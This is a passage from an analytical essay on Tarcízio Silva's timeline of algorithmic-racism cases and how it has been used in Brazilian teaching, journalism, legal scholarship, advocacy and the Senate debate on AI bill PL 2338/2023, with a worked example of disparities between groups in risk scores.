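Whether a risk is *unacceptable* is a further judgement, and frequency matters more to it in some cases than in others. Silva lists emotion recognition among the uses that the law should treat as unacceptable, and groups it with physiognomy and phrenology, the old practices of reading character from the face and skull. If the method is unsound in itself, the number of documented failures hardly matters. He also lists systems that track workers and predict their behaviour. An employer could answer that such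 a system prevents accidents and seldom treats anyone unfairly, and a handful of documented abuses would not settle the matter. A regulator would need the employer's records to know how many workers the system had monitored, how many it had penalised, and whether it penalised Black workers more often than others who did the same work.

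## How the timeline is used in teaching, journalism, law and advocacy

Silva thinks critics can say that a system does harm without first obtaining a company's or a police force's records. In *Fighting Algorithmic Racism*, his chapter in the collection *Inteligência Artificial e Algoritmos* (Gonçalves, Torre and Melo, 2024), he argues for public audits, in which people test or document a system from outside and publish the result. He gives evidence from ethnography, data gathering and journalism the same standing as evidence from examining code. A list of cases fits this approach because it gathers scattered findings where other people can use them.

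Silva also says that specialists pay too little attention to existing models. He cites a count by Ziv Epstein and colleagues of more than 7,000 papers published at a leading machine-learning conference between 1987 and 2017. Proposals for new models outnumbered studies of existing ones by about ten to one. Pablo Nunes of the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança says that facial-recognition projects in Brazil are similarly multiplying faster than research into their effects.

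### What a test from outside can find

Silva uses *#BuscaPorIgualdade* ("search for equality"), a campaign by the collective Desabafo Social, as his example of an audit by non-specialists. He had included the campaign in his 2019 table. The collective searched for everyday words such as "people", "family" and "skin" and found almost exclusively white people in the results. It then repeated searches with the word "black" added, to remind the agencies that a Black family is also a family.

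He classifies the campaign as a "sock puppet audit", Christian Sandvig and colleagues' term for tests that simulate the behaviour of users. The term fits only loosely, since such audits normally use software to pose as many different users, whereas Desabafo Social filmed a small number of its own searches. But anyone with a browser could repeat those searches, which is an advantage over a study that depends on a company's cooperation.

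If the second search, for "black family", brings up plenty of pictures, the agency cannot explain the first page of results by saying that it has no pictures of Black families. The videos are still consistent with at least two explanations. Photographers may tag white families "family" and Black families "black family", or the agency may rank pictures by past sales, which keeps whatever customers bought before at the top. An outsider cannot tell which is happening, but the fix would be new tags in the first case and a new ranking formula in the second.

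Most cases on the timeline have a weakness, because people outside a company can usually show what its system did but only rarely why. Silva answers that harmful effects matter even if the developers didn't intend them or nobody can measure a fault in the code.

Human rights law gives him some support. Henriques and Sampaio quote the definition of discrimination in the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and Access Now published in 2018. It covers any distinction that has the "purpose or effect" of preventing people from enjoying their rights equally, so a complainant need not prove a motive. (Whether a page of stock photographs prevents anyone from enjoying a right is debatable. A refused loan is a much easier case.)

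Software can produce disparities between groups even when its code has no fault. Silva quotes the computer scientist Rediet Abebe on software that gives people risk scores, for instance to predict who will commit another crime. Abebe writes that if two groups have different underlying rates of the predicted outcome, any way of assigning the scores will produce some kind of disparity between them.

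| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the software flags | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who do not | 10 | 4 |

The software wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended (20 per cent), compared with 4 of 80 in group B (5 per cent). Such a person is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A. Two other measures are the same for both groups: 75 per cent of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and the software catches 60 per cent of those who will. An outsider who documented the false alarms would have found a real harm, even though an engineer checking the code would find no bug. In practice, the "underlying rates" of reoffending usually come from arrest records, which also reflect where the police look.

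Silva's answer is therefore good enough for deciding whether a harm occurred and whether a system should be in use at all, but less useful for repairing the system. Shutterstock later improved its filter options. Silva calls the campaign one factor in that change, along with other pressure and competition from new picture agencies that specialised in Black people. A filter helps customers who already want a picture of a Black family, but on its own it doesn't change what other customers see when they type "family", which was the original complaint.

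### Teaching and journalism

There is little evidence that teachers use the timeline itself. The University of São Paulo's platform for course materials has a copy of Silva's 2019 paper, which links to the timeline, but this does not show that a lecturer asked students to follow the link.

In early 2025 the Federal University of Minas Gerais offered master's and doctoral students a 60-hour elective, *Dispositivos de poder, racialidade e tecnologia* (UFMG, 2025), which covered algorithmic racism, the subject of Silva's timeline, along with data colonialism and digital surveillance. Silva has also taught the public, taking part in a course and a discussion evening at two of Sesc São Paulo's centres in October 2019, as part of a programme on "Black technologies". The timeline's cases would suit both settings, because examples such as a mislabelled photograph can be explained without mathematics.

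Academic interest seems to have later moved from the timeline to Silva's 2022 book. *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, a journal interview with him, focuses on the book and describes it as one of the first works in Brazil to treat the subject systematically and critically. The book contains some of the same cases and is easier to assign and cite than a blog page that changes.

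The clearest use in journalism is Hercog and Melo's 2019 opinion article in Brasil de Fato. They open with the first facial-recognition arrest in Salvador and argue that police cameras are only one of many technologies with racist criteria. They then turn to other countries, mentioning a British passport-photo system that worked for white people and failed with Black people, and American Civil Liberties Union research on errors in police face recognition. Finally, they cite the timeline and list nine of Silva's examples.

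The nine examples support the claim about variety well, since they include advertising, image search, selfie filters and language tools. They don't strengthen the case against police cameras, because none of them involves the police. They also can't support Hercog and Melo's larger claim about racial bias in the platforms' production chains, because all nine are faults in finished products. That claim would need evidence from earlier in the chain, such as who labels the training data and on what terms.

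The article also illustrates a risk of circularity. The Google Photos case, for example, went from the Guardian to Silva's list and then to Brasil de Fato, so a reader who sees it in all three places still has only one piece of evidence. Reporters would learn more from the list if they treated each entry as a lead and asked whether the system is still in use and whether anyone in Brazil has had the same experience. Krishma Carreira, a researcher at the Methodist University of São Paulo, proposes a method for this sort of reporting on automated decisions in public services in the same 2024 book as Silva's chapter. Melo co-edited the book, so at least some of the timeline's users belong to the same small circle as its author.

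### Legal scholarship and advocacy

Henriques and Sampaio have no such obvious tie to Silva. They cite the timeline in the introduction to their article on children's rights, writing that there is no lack of examples of discriminatory algorithmic decisions and that the timeline "leaves no doubt" about it. They do not discuss any of its entries there, but use it to establish their premise in one sentence before turning to what the law should do.

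The timeline is sound proof that such decisions occur. On the next page, however, they write that discriminatory results "have been constant", a claim about frequency that a list of cases cannot support. The timeline also doesn't show that children suffer more than adults. They support that claim with other arguments, such as that children are still forming their view of the world and will live with the consequences for longer.

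IRIS published its 2024 paper to inform a United Nations special rapporteur's report on AI and racial discrimination. Silva edited the paper with Fernanda Rodrigues, the institute's head of research, and the two wrote its introduction. They say that in Brazil the possibility of racial discrimination entering AI "can be considered a fact", based on emblematic cases, scientific literature and the work of civil society. The cases they name include facial recognition in public spaces, the moderation of posts and advertisements, and the precarious position of platform workers. The list ends with "among others", and a footnote there cites the Desvelar repository.

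This paper cites the repository to show that the named cases are not the only ones. The repository does that adequately, provided readers open the link. The citation is a weak endorsement because Silva is citing his own project.

Two years later, in a submission to a federal consultation on racism on digital platforms, the institute listed examples such as image generators that reinforce degrading stereotypes (IRIS, 2026). It argued that these examples reflect how historical racism shapes the design of AI, and that nobody should treat them as isolated or attribute them to skewed datasets alone. The submission takes its definition of algorithmic racism from Silva's book.

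It is fair to conclude that the cases are "not isolated" when different companies' products fail the same groups over many years. The cause is harder to establish from cases. Skewed datasets alone could produce a similar pattern across many companies, particularly if the companies train on the same public collections. Testing that explanation would require looking at what happens after the data improve, and at decisions made by people rather than datasets, such as where a city puts its cameras.

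### The debate on Brazil's AI bill

Silva has spoken in the Senate on AI regulation at least twice, drawing on collected cases both times. The first time was on 12 May 2022, before a commission of jurists drafting a replacement for three earlier bills. The transcript, *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (Senado Federal, 2022), introduces him as a "curator" at Desvelar. He told the jurists that his remarks came from his own "studies and mappings". He argued that the record of harm justified a stricter text with more legal force, and he objected to an article in the draft referring to the neutrality of technology. He also promised the commission his book, which contained some of the cases behind his argument.

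The commission's work led to PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023, which is now before Congress. On 31 October 2023, Silva spoke about the bill by video to the Senate's temporary committee on AI, at a hearing on cybercrime and criminal justice. This time he cited the collection itself, mentioning "a mapping that I carry out" in his project Desvelar, with funding from the Mozilla Foundation, according to the transcript, *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Senado Federal, 2023). So he was still running the mapping himself in late 2023, though he switched to "we" in the same sentence.

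He used the mapping to argue that a law built on principles is not enough, because journalists, researchers and others have already recorded so much individual and collective harm. The cases show that harm happened at companies that professed good intentions, but not that binding rules would have prevented it. To judge that, a legislator would want to compare places or periods with and without such rules.

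In his slides for the committee, Silva recommended that anyone introducing a high-risk system on a large scale should first have to show that it respects people's rights and that they can control the harm. People whom a system treated badly would then no longer have to work out the cause from outside, because the organisation with the code and data would have to account for the system before using it. He also wanted Brazil to be stricter than the European Union, arguing that poverty, police violence and a fragile justice system make the same technology more dangerous in Brazil.

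It was one of many contributions. Gomes (2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, analyses the transcripts of 14 hearings by this committee, with 104 participants, 89 of them outside guests. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments. The text sorts AI systems into risk levels according to their effects on human life and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A special committee in the Chamber of Deputies then held 12 more hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In July 2026, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

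### Citation and influence

None of these sources shows that the list changed a decision, a product or a legal text. The bill already took a risk-based approach when Silva addressed the committee in 2023, and his slides praised it for that, so there is little reason to credit his cases with its risk levels. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, also demanded more than principles when she spoke on the same panel as Silva in 2022, and she said that she would concentrate on regulation more than on new examples of bias.

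IRIS claims an effect on the federal government. Silva and Rodrigues write that "data and analyses" on racism and AI led the executive branch to record the problem in official documents. They name the presidential message on the 2024–2027 spending plan, a policy for young Black people, and a report on online racism from the Ministry of Racial Equality and the presidency's communication secretariat. The claim is plausible, but they credit research in general rather than the timeline, and as researchers on the subject they have an interest in that conclusion.

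There is better evidence that public audits have had an influence. Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates had fallen at the three companies from *Gender Shades*. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and according to Silva's chapter, both companies' systems still performed worst on Black women. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace anyway, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. Five companies are a small sample, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison makes it likely that publicity contributed to the change.

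No similar before-and-after comparison exists for the timeline. Its cases include both *Gender Shades* and Desabafo Social's searches, but it probably did not contribute to Desabafo Social's success, because Silva's chapter dates Shutterstock's filters to 2017, two years before the first firm evidence that his list existed.
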